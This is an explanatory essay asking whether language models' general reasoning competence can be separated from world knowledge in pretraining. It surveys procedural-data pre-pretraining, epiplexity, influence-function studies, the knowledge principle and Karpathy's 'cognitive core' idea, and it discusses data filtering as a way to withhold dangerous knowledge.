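# General Competence and World Knowledge in Pretraining Data: Whether the Two Can Be Separated

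## What a language model can learn from its training data

A language model is a computer program that takes the words of a text so far and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these weights by training the network to predict trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and the names of rivers during training, without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions.

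A language model learns roughly two kinds of things from its training data. One is how to carry out operations, such as keeping track of a changing situation or copying a name from three paragraphs back. The other is information about the world. In ordinary training, the model learns both at once from the same text. Much of the interest in telling them apart is practical. If the operations depend on the patterns in the data rather than on its subject matter, developers might be able to build a capable model that lacks, for example, the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous. That is much less likely if a model's ability to carry out operations and its knowledge of facts increase together.

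### Prediction, loss and the transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

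During training the right answer is always at hand, since it is simply the next token in the corpus. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a text of T tokens, the figure that researchers report is the average:

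L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and researchers compute them on text kept out of training. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Averaging is a bigger problem for separating general competence from world knowledge. A model can miss a token because it lacks a fact or because it has lost track of who is speaking, and the average loss combines both kinds of error.

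The standard architecture for these models is the transformer, which keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and revises it through a stack of a dozen to a hundred or more layers. The two main kinds of layer, attention and MLP, alternate. An attention layer updates the vector at each position with a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, where the weights depend on how well the positions match. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention lets the vector at "it" draw on the vector at "chicken". An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens.

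Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus, which for Llama 3.1 405B contained over 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant, for instance by training on instructions paired with good responses.

Some researchers also train the model briefly before pretraining, on data that need not be language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) call this pre-pretraining and define it as two consecutive runs of the same training procedure. The first run trains on a special dataset for a limited number of steps. The second starts from the resulting weights and trains on ordinary text. Other groups call much the same thing "procedural pretraining" or "warm-up".

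### Structure and content

Here is a string of the sort that Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, generated by the million:

`1 2 3 P | 2 1`

The string records operations on a stack, a memory in which items are added and removed only at the top. Each number goes on top (a "push"), and P takes the top item off (a "pop"). After the bar, the string lists what remains, from the top down. Here 1, 2 and 3 go on, P removes the 3, and 2 is left on top of 1. Anyone who has learned the rule can complete any string of this kind, whether the symbols are numbers, letters or the names of fish.

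In the sentence "The capital of Australia is ...", a reader can tell from grammar and from similar sentences that the name of a city probably comes next. Nothing in the sentence favours Canberra over Sydney, so a reader who doesn't know the fact has to guess.

*Structure* means the patterns of dependence among the tokens of a dataset, whatever the tokens refer to. In the stack string, what follows the bar depends on every push and pop before it. *Content* means the information that the data carries about the world, people or any other subject. The sentence about Australia has both, while the stack string has only structure. Researchers call sequences like the stack string *procedural data*, meaning that an explicit algorithm generates them and they do not refer to the world. Other examples are balanced brackets such as `([{}])`, sorted lists and cellular automata (rows of cells that change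 step by step under a fixed rule).

Two further terms describe the model rather than the data. *General competence* is the ability to perform operations that apply across subjects, such as tracking state, inferring a rule from examples or chaining steps. *World knowledge* consists of the facts about the world that a model can produce without finding them in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt already contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a model can complete a later sentence about Australia's capital by copying, even if the word Canberra never appeared in its training data.

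The definitions leave open whether structure produces competence and content produces knowledge, because that is the main point in dispute.

Besides operations and facts, a model also picks up *dispositions* from training, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word missing and consider what a model could learn from filling each gap. It could learn a little mathematics from "The square root of 4 is", and it could learn from "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. It could pick up a small disposition from "The professor said that". If the next word in the corpus is usually "he", the model may come to associate professors with men and treat people unfairly as a result. Safety researchers are concerned with larger dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, to flatter or to accept correction.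 Human writing contains plenty of all three, and a model in pretraining has to predict those passages just as it has to predict passages that state facts.

### Know-how that comes with a subject

The stack and the capital are easy to classify as competence or knowledge, but most of what people want from a model is not. Long division is unlike the name of a capital, because someone who has learned it can divide numbers they have never seen. But children learn it from lessons about division, and a language model learns it from text about division, not from strings of brackets. Running an experiment also combines the two. "Change one thing at a time and keep a control" is a general method, but knowing which things matter when growing bacteria requires learning microbiology.

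The distinction between general competence and world knowledge resembles an older one in philosophy. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces the older distinction to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 separated knowing that from knowing how, which cognitive scientists later recast as declarative and procedural knowledge. In the paper's tennis example, a player can learn the technique of a serve as a set of explicit statements, but the ability to hit one develops through practice. The gap between description and practice is narrower for a language model. A page of worked long division describes the method and also serves as an exercise, because the model must predict each digit.

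Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half of the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation. For the calculations, the influential documents often demonstrated a method, in formulas or code, and seldom contained the answer. These documents are still about particular subjects, such as slopes and equations, but a model can apply what it learns from them to new numbers.

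So a two-way split is too coarse, and there are at least three layers:

| Layer | Example | Data that could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract operations | Tracking what is on a stack; copying an earlier item | Any data with the right structure, including procedural data |
| Subject-specific methods | Long division; running a controlled experiment on bacteria | Text that describes or demonstrates the method |
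| Facts | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Text that states or implies the fact |

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) divides knowledge more finely, into four types borrowed from education research: facts, methods, conceptual knowledge (the categories and principles that relate facts to each other), and metacognitive knowledge (such as which strategy tends to work in which situation). Conceptual knowledge would belong partly in each of the lower two rows of the table. Metacognitive knowledge is harder to place because some of it, such as "check your work", applies everywhere, while some, such as knowing which laboratory assay tends to give false positives, does not.

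There is also no sharp boundary between abstract operations and the rest of what a model learns. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" across the intervening "cabinet", much as a closing bracket matches an opening one across the text between them. But a model also has to learn that "keys" is plural, which is a fact about English.

"Procedural data" is the meaningless output of an algorithm, from which a model can learn abstract operations. It differs from what Ruis and colleagues call "procedural knowledge", which is know-how about subject-specific methods that a model gets from meaningful text. The difference matters for safety because a person who wants to misuse biology or chemistry needs working methods at least as much as isolated facts.

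### How an experiment can pull them apart

Ordinary pretraining makes it hard to tell where an ability came from, because nearly every document contains both structure and content. The size and diversity of the training data matter greatly for factual knowledge, but according to *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), researchers understand far less about which features of the data produce reasoning. One way to address this is to train a model on structure alone first.

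Researchers write a short program that generates procedural data, train a new model on its output, and then train the same model on ordinary text. They also train a second model of the same size on the text alone, with the same settings. They then compare the two models by their loss on held-out text or their scores on particular tasks. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, use both measures. For the tasks, they fine-tune each model on questions that take several linked steps to answer.

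If the model with the extra phase does better, the gain comes from data that contained no facts about the world. In their runs on language and code, Jiang and colleagues take the precaution of resetting the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, to random values between the two phases. This erases what the model had learned about particular symbols, so whatever carries over to the new data must lie in how the network processes tokens.

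Any early training might help, regardless of its content. To test this, Hu and colleagues include models trained first on random strings and others trained first on more natural text. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the procedural sequences, which keeps the tokens but destroys their order. Shinnick and colleagues use the strictest control. They keep the input strings and change only the rule, so that a pop removes the oldest item instead of the newest and the stack becomes a queue. Under that rule, `1 2 3 P` leaves `2 3`. The two datasets look almost the same, so any difference in their effect must come from the computation they require.

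Jiang and colleagues distinguish two designs for these comparisons. In the *additive* design, they put procedural tokens before a fixed amount of text. This tests whether the abstract data contributes something that the text does not. In the *substitutive* design, they cut the text until the model only just matches the final loss of the model trained on text alone. This measures how much text the abstract data can replace.

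Hu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of replacing some training on text with training on a formal language (a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as balanced brackets). One model reaches a certain loss after 10,000 steps on text. Another reaches the same loss after 500 steps on a formal language and 6,000 on text. Each formal-language step therefore replaces eight text steps, and the second model needs 6,500 steps in total, 35% fewer than the first.

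The two models can still differ in what they have learned, even though their loss is equal. The second was trained on 40% less text, which presumably contained fewer facts, so it must predict other things better to reach the same loss. This should worry someone who wants the same model for less money, but it is useful to someone who wants competence with less knowledge.

Both designs finish with a long phase of ordinary text, so neither can show how competent a model could become without world knowledge. Researchers who want to find out start instead with the full pretraining corpus and remove a chosen subject, a practice called data filtering. They then measure what the model loses besides knowledge of that subject.

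Together, the two kinds of experiment bear on three questions. The first is whether general competence comes from the structure of the data, its content, or a mixture that differs from one ability to the next. The second is whether developers can withhold knowledge of a dangerous subject, methods as well as facts, and still produce a competent model that cannot easily regain what they left out. The third is whether they can withhold dispositions in the same way. As an early hint on the third question, Jurafsky and Martin report that filtering toxic text out of the corpus yields models that are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

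## The case that general competence comes from structure

According to the structure hypothesis, text trains good language models because of how its parts depend on each other, and its meaning matters much less. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the value of natural language for pretraining "stems from its underlying structure, rather than its semantics".

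Proponents of this view argue that text is an incomplete record of people thinking and of the world they think about. Much of it consists of arguments, instructions and worked solutions, and a person went through some process to produce each one. A model predicts the next word better if it can carry out a similar process, so training pushes it to learn how. If general competence comes from learning these processes, training on data with no meaning should also produce it, provided that predicting the data takes enough computation.

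Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain "entirely on clean synthetic data" and then fine-tune on a small, curated body of text, from which the model would learn what words mean. They want to move away from ordinary text because good text is running out, carries human biases, and mixes knowledge with reasoning. So far they have tried a modest version of the plan, in which they pre-pretrained a model on neural cellular automata with randomly generated rules. This improved the model's later predictions of ordinary text.

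Lee and colleagues argue that automata can help with English because they train a model to infer rules from context, which language, mathematics and code also require. They argue that automata train this ability more directly than text does. In text, a model can often guess the next word without working anything out, because certain words go together. But each automaton sequence follows its own hidden rule, and there are too many possible rules to memorise, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence.

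### Reasoning that stays tied to its examples

Two of these researchers, Seungwook Han and Pulkit Agrawal, had already argued more broadly, with other colleagues, that ordinary pretraining ties reasoning to the knowledge it was learned with, so that the reasoning fails in unfamiliar settings (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*). They tested six models on easy programming tasks in two little-used languages. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands, which move along a tape and change its contents. A Befunge program is a grid of characters, and execution can travel across it in any direction. The prompt gave the full rules of the language and examples with explanations.

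Average accuracy was about 12% in Brainf\*\*k and 29% in Befunge. In Brainf\*\*k, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words correctly about two times in three, while no other model got past 13%. Only o1 sorted five items correctly, in 1% of attempts. In Befunge, most models could print words after seeing ten examples, but none could compute factorials. Han and colleagues chose tasks that such models solve easily in Python, and they conclude that the models' grasp of the algorithms did not transfer to these languages.

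These models are about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also measures more than understanding. Sorting with only eight commands takes a long program that a single slip can ruin, and a person who understands sorting perfectly well might fail too. o1 is also a problem for the argument. Like the others, it started from text, and Han and colleagues attribute its lead to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and shifts its weights towards whatever earned a reward. If reinforcement learning works after text pretraining, the damage from text can't be entirely permanent.

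They argue that next-token prediction lets a model lower its loss without learning the method behind the data. A model can learn from lines such as `5+3=8` and `4+7=11` that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Similarly, when a user asks for Python code in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, many models still write code in which lists start at 0.

The remedy comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero skipped the human games and played better. Because AlphaZero also differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. One program studied games by the top 100 players, then trained with reinforcement learning under a penalty for straying from what it had learned. Developers commonly use such a penalty with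 language models, which can otherwise drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The other program used reinforcement learning without studying any human games. It won 66% of its games against the first program when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. The penalty matters a lot here, and Han and colleagues accept that the two programs could end up playing equally well without it if training were unlimited.

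They also tested a small language model on multiple-choice questions about which vector is at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When they trained it on questions paired with answers before using reinforcement learning, it got every training question right but only 80% of the new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, which left no intermediate steps for reinforcement learning to improve. But the model had already been pretrained on a great deal of text, so the experiment tests fine-tuning and is only weak evidence about pretraining.

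Han and colleagues therefore want reinforcement learning to start in pretraining, before the model has any text to imitate. An untrained model would almost never hit on a correct solution to reward, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10^46 sequences of ten tokens. So they propose a curriculum of synthetic tasks that need only a few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. Ten symbols allow only ten billion sequences of the same length. The tasks and the vocabulary would grow gradually. To move to language, developers would keep the network's middle layers and adapt the layers that handle token input and output.

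They would also give the model a small context window, the amount of text it can process at once, because the model can exploit more accidental correlations when the window is larger. An external memory would hold the facts, and the model would learn what to fetch from it and what to write to it. To cover a new subject, developers would add entries to the memory.

Han and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, because it has to generate its data during training, and that badly chosen synthetic tasks could limit a model just as human text does. They also admit that knowledge and reasoning can be hard to tell apart. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be thinking about heat or just following habit. They answer that a model may store conclusions it needs often, as long as it can also reason without them.

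### Models that remember less

A popular name for the goal is the *cognitive core*, Andrej Karpathy's term for a small model that gives up encyclopedic knowledge but keeps the ability to solve problems. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining does "two things that are unrelated": the model picks up knowledge, and it becomes intelligent, because the patterns in internet text give rise to small circuits for tasks such as learning from examples in the prompt.

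Karpathy thinks the knowledge does harm, because models rely on it when they should be working something out. While he was writing a chatbot program called nanochat, he replaced a standard component with his own code, and AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. He told Patel that people are poor at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can memorise a string of random characters after seeing it once or twice. These are an experienced engineer's impressions, and they don't show that a model with less memory would reason better.

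Karpathy guesses that a billion parameters could be enough for a cognitive core, against roughly a trillion in the leading models of 2025. He argues that most internet text is junk, so large models use most of their capacity for "memory work instead of cognitive work". A cognitive core would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. To build one, developers would use today's large models to strip the training data down to the parts that teach thinking. In a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy had similarly argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. His position is milder than the structure hypothesis, since the cleaned-up data would still have meaning. Researchers at the company Goodfire have tried another route, which is to remove memorised material from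 a trained network.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) wants much the same result from an enormous model. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate (which sets how far the weights move at each step). Gwern hopes that such large steps would throw the network out of solutions that fit only particular examples and into one that generalises. The network would perform badly until late in training and memorise little.

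Gwern starts from a puzzle. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet it does far worse than people at most tasks. People also seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data. Gwern suspects that the brain is a very large network trained in roughly this way, but labels the proposal "unlikely".

### How a simple rule can teach more than it contains

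An obvious objection to training on procedural data is that there seems to be almost nothing to learn from it. A program of a few lines can generate gigabytes of this data, but all of it follows from those few lines.

Information theory appears to agree. Shannon entropy, written H, is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the outcome of a random process, and no deterministic function f can increase it:

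H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Applying a rule f to a string x adds at most the length of the rule and a constant:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by these measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short. Yet it plays better than any human, and its weights hold megabytes of information about how to play.

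This problem arises because both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who can simply run the rule, and a language model can't do that. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. An unlimited observer can find out what the grid will look like after a thousand steps by computing all thousand. A learner without enough computing power to do this has to notice that some patterns stay put, that others, called gliders, travel across the grid, and that their collisions have particular outcomes. These abstractions aren't in the rules of the game, and the learner needs them only because its computing power is limited.

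Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program, and it falls as the program's predictions improve. For the best program, the length is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term is the data's *time-bounded entropy*. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on the idea, describes epiplexity as "the amount of structure that the best model extracts from data". Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that model. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program beats the very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. The string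 010101... is low in both.

A small experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows the difference. They used a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so it takes eight bits to specify a rule. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained a language model to predict the last row from the first.

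| Rule | What the rule does to the row | How training went | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps just shift the row | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Low |
| 30 | Scrambles the row, with no shortcut that the model could find | No progress | Almost none |
| 54 | Produces patterns that move and collide | Loss kept falling slowly | High |

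All three rules are equally short, and the model saw the same amount of data for each, but the rules differed in how much a limited learner could usefully store about the result.

In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the intermediate rows one by one. With little compute, these models did worse than models that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of compute, they suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and were applying it. So the abstractions seem to come from the limit on computation.

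General competence also requires that the abstractions a model learns be useful on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

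That result shows transfer from chess to chess. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, argues that some patterns are common to almost all data that a computer could generate. A monkey typing at random will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but it will get there sooner at a computer than at a typewriter. At the typewriter it has to get every letter right by luck, while at the computer it only has to type a program that prints the works, which is shorter than the works because English has regularities. Random input to a computer therefore yields structured output far more often than random typing does.

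The mathematics is short. Suppose a researcher picks a program c from some class with probability p(c) and runs it on random bits. The probability of getting a dataset x in this way is

m(x) = Σ p(c) × p_c(x)

where p_c(x) is the probability that program c produces x. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so m(x) ≥ p(c) × p_c(x) for every program in the class. Taking logarithms, someone who predicts with m needs at most log₂ 1/p(c) more bits than someone who knew from the start which program was running. If the researcher picks that program one time in 1,024, the penalty is ten bits, whether the dataset has a thousand tokens or a trillion. A model trained on the output of many random programs learns to approximate m, and so should come to predict any source in the class well, even one it has never seen.

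Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, fed the output through more such networks, and trained a transformer on the results. Without training on real text, the model predicted Wikipedia and computer code much better than chance. It also beat a simple statistical model that counts which characters follow which in the same passage, and larger versions did better. With further training on real data, it reached roughly the same final loss as a model trained only on real data, about a million examples sooner, but it had already trained on about 20 million synthetic examples. It still failed at some very easy tasks, such as repeating six random bits in reverse order. Bloem thinks such models mainly learn "general computational structure" rather than world knowledge.

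### Where the argument stops

The penalty in Bloem's theorem grows with the length of the program that describes the source. A program that writes Wikipedia has to contain its facts and the methods its articles explain, so the penalty for real text is enormous. The model incurs this penalty while it learns that content from the text. The theorem therefore supports the idea that abstract data could produce a good learner, but that learner would still have to get its facts and subject-specific methods elsewhere.

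Epiplexity has a different limitation, which is that it counts facts as structural information. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content", and that this information may be useless for a given task. If a corpus repeats thousands of times that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the best program will store the fact, because doing so saves bits at every mention, and the stored fact adds to the epiplexity. Text had the highest epiplexity of the kinds of data Finzi and colleagues compared, ahead of chess games and images, and they suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. Since the score includes facts, this result is as compatible with the view that models benefit from the content of text as it is with the structure hypothesis.

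The theory shows that a limited learner can extract something reusable from meaningless data, but neither the theory nor the advocates have shown that this would be enough for general competence. Lee and colleagues trained on as much as 98 billion tokens of ordinary text after the automata data, and they list whether text can be replaced as an open question. Even Karpathy told Patel that a cognitive core would need "some basic curriculum" of knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head.

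## The case that competence depends on knowledge

Karpathy's "basic curriculum" could be as small as a slim primer or as large as most of an encyclopedia. Computer scientists were arguing about how much knowledge competence requires long before language models existed, and *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) made the classic case that it requires a lot. Its *knowledge principle* holds that a program does a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes a field's methods and rules of thumb as well as its facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore credited competence mostly to the two lower layers of the earlier table, subject-specific methods and facts, and thought that abstract operations achieve little on their own.

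### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum think of intelligence as the power to find a good solution quickly among an immense number of candidates. Knowledge of a field rules out many more candidates than a general method that works in any field, such as trying options in turn and backing out of dead ends. They doubt that anyone could reduce this knowledge to general principles without losing most of its power. Remembering something also takes much less effort than working it out, even for a good reasoner that could in theory work out whatever it needed. They point out that most people who know about electricity learned about it from others, not from their own experiments.

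Their main evidence was Dendral, a program from Stanford that worked out the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures left to consider fell as Dendral's builders added knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
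| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR, another laboratory measurement | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the specialised NMR rules removed all but one. But the size of each step depends on the order in which the builders added the rules. Some of the reduction is also due to the measurements, since the NMR rules are useless without an NMR reading of the sample.

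Lenat and Feigenbaum also cite Mycin, which gave medical advice, and R1, which the computer maker DEC had used since 1981. Both programs worked through their if-then rules in a simple, exhaustive way, so their power had to come from the rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence at many narrow tasks.

This evidence shows only what happens when knowledge grows and a weak reasoner stays the same, because nobody in 1987 had a strong general reasoner to test with little knowledge. The programs were also brittle. Lenat and Feigenbaum joke that one built to diagnose skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. Their remedy was more knowledge, specifically the enormous stock of common sense that people rely on outside their own field. Lenat had already begun to write this down by hand in a project called Cyc. By 1995, the project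 had taken a person-century of work and contained about a million statements (Lenat 1995, *CYC*).

This forecast of how programs would acquire knowledge did badly. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected hand-coding to be the fastest method until a program knew enough to learn by reading, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of colleagues who hoped for a shortcut. Language models are big neural nets that start from random weights. But they became competent by training on trillions of words about specific things, as the knowledge principle would lead one to expect.

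### Tracing answers back to documents

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask which training documents an answer depends on. Ruis and colleagues did this with two of Cohere's Command R models in the 2024 study described earlier.

The obvious way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. For 5 million documents, that would take 5 million training runs. Ruis and colleagues instead used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect from the finished model. For a document x and a model with weights θ,

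influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

L is the loss on the document, and its gradient ∇L shows how training on the document pushes each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse turns that push into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f shows how much that movement would raise or lower it. The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that covers only the MLP layers.

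Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that needed calculation. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions, even when the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. Control questions that looked like the calculations but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show it either, so similar wording doesn't explain the pattern.

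Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They found answers to 7% of the calculations with the smaller model and none with the larger, even though the answers to many individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. But documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One contained a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another contained a multiple-choice question about the slope formula.

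Individual documents also had less influence on the calculations than on the factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for calculations than for facts, so the calculations may not draw on a wider spread of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. The safer reading is that the same documents contribute to many calculations.

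The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that did contain the answers, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also treated the attention layers as fixed, so the method can't detect what those layers learned from the documents.

### What later experiments add

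Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later tested this method in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, influence functions often failed to point to those sentences. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves, while 66% mentioned just one.

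So if an answer doesn't appear near the top of a ranking, that is weak evidence that the model never used the answer. This somewhat weakens the result for calculations. The contrast with factual questions is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

Deleting text and retraining is more reliable, and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) could do this because its models had at most 152 million parameters. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was arithmetic in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and traces of code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and the test reversed the order (take 7, add 45, multiply by 3). Once the larger model had begun to solve a few of these problems, the researchers continued its training without one of the four forms.

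The model solved 148 of the 200 test problems when randomly chosen text was removed, 126 without the single facts, and none without the worked examples. Removing the explanations or the code traces made little difference. The score of zero exaggerates the value of the worked examples, because they had the same layout as the test and the model may have lost the layout along with the method.

A model can also learn a method from a written description, but only if it has already learned how descriptions relate to actions. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the source code of invented functions without showing any outputs. This alone taught the models almost nothing about what the functions would output. When the models had first trained on other functions with both code and worked examples, the best open model they tested got 37% of the new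 functions' outputs right. After that preparation, a single piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples.

Code is the pretraining data that most resembles procedural data, and Ruis and colleagues found a lot of it among the influential documents. The largest excess, about ten times the expected share, came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people explain code and mathematics. Other code sources appeared at about twice the expected rate. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated standalone programs, stripped of comments, from pages that mix code with explanation in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Models trained with the standalone programs were better at programming but scored about 14% lower on mathematics than models that got more of everything else instead. Zhao and colleagues credit the mixed pages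 for the gains in reasoning that others had attributed to code. Because the total amount of training was fixed, their result means that bare code helped mathematics less than the text it displaced, though it may still have helped.

### A finding that both sides can use

The models learned methods instead of storing answers, which supports the structure hypothesis. Such methods can carry over to more than new numbers. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could then use those algorithms in other programming languages.

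But the methods were specific to their subjects. Documents that helped with slopes mostly didn't help with other kinds of calculation, although one might expect them to if all mathematical text trained a single general ability. This isn't decisive, because influence functions are good at finding documents that matter more than others and would hardly detect an ability that nearly every document strengthens a little.

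An experiment by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues suggests how the two views might fit together. They trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then trained both briefly on the same arithmetic data. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Without the arithmetic data, training on code did not help on the test. So the earlier training made the model much quicker to learn a method, but it still needed arithmetic data to learn it.

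### The argument from judgement

Another argument that competence depends on knowledge is that a lot of skilled work consists of small judgements that nobody spells out as steps, and those judgements need background facts.

Lenat and Feigenbaum give the sentences "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen". The grammar is identical, and only someone who knows how big boxes and pens usually are can tell that the first pen is an enclosure. Requests to a chatbot often depend on unstated knowledge of this kind. Choosing a hypothesis also depends on background knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit thinks of other products by the same company, or of leaks in water pipes, and tries the likeliest fault first. A flawless reasoner without that background would have no reason to prefer one fault to another, and would face a search like Dendral's, with its 43 million candidates.

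Background knowledge also helps people notice mistakes. *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who types 5 × 10 into a calculator and gets 500. The person senses at once that something is wrong because they expected 50. The paper's neuroscience is about human brains and may not apply to language models, but the logic does, because recognizing a wrong result requires some idea of what it should be.

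The usual reply is that a model can look facts up. Developers can connect it to a search engine or database, which is called retrieval, or put a whole textbook in the prompt. Karpathy intends the cognitive core to work this way, and there is good evidence that the approach works. Cook and colleagues found that models executed a function more reliably with its code in the prompt than after training on the code. Retrieval can supply methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of 32 million short routines taken from earlier worked solutions. Retrieving routines from it improved models' reasoning.

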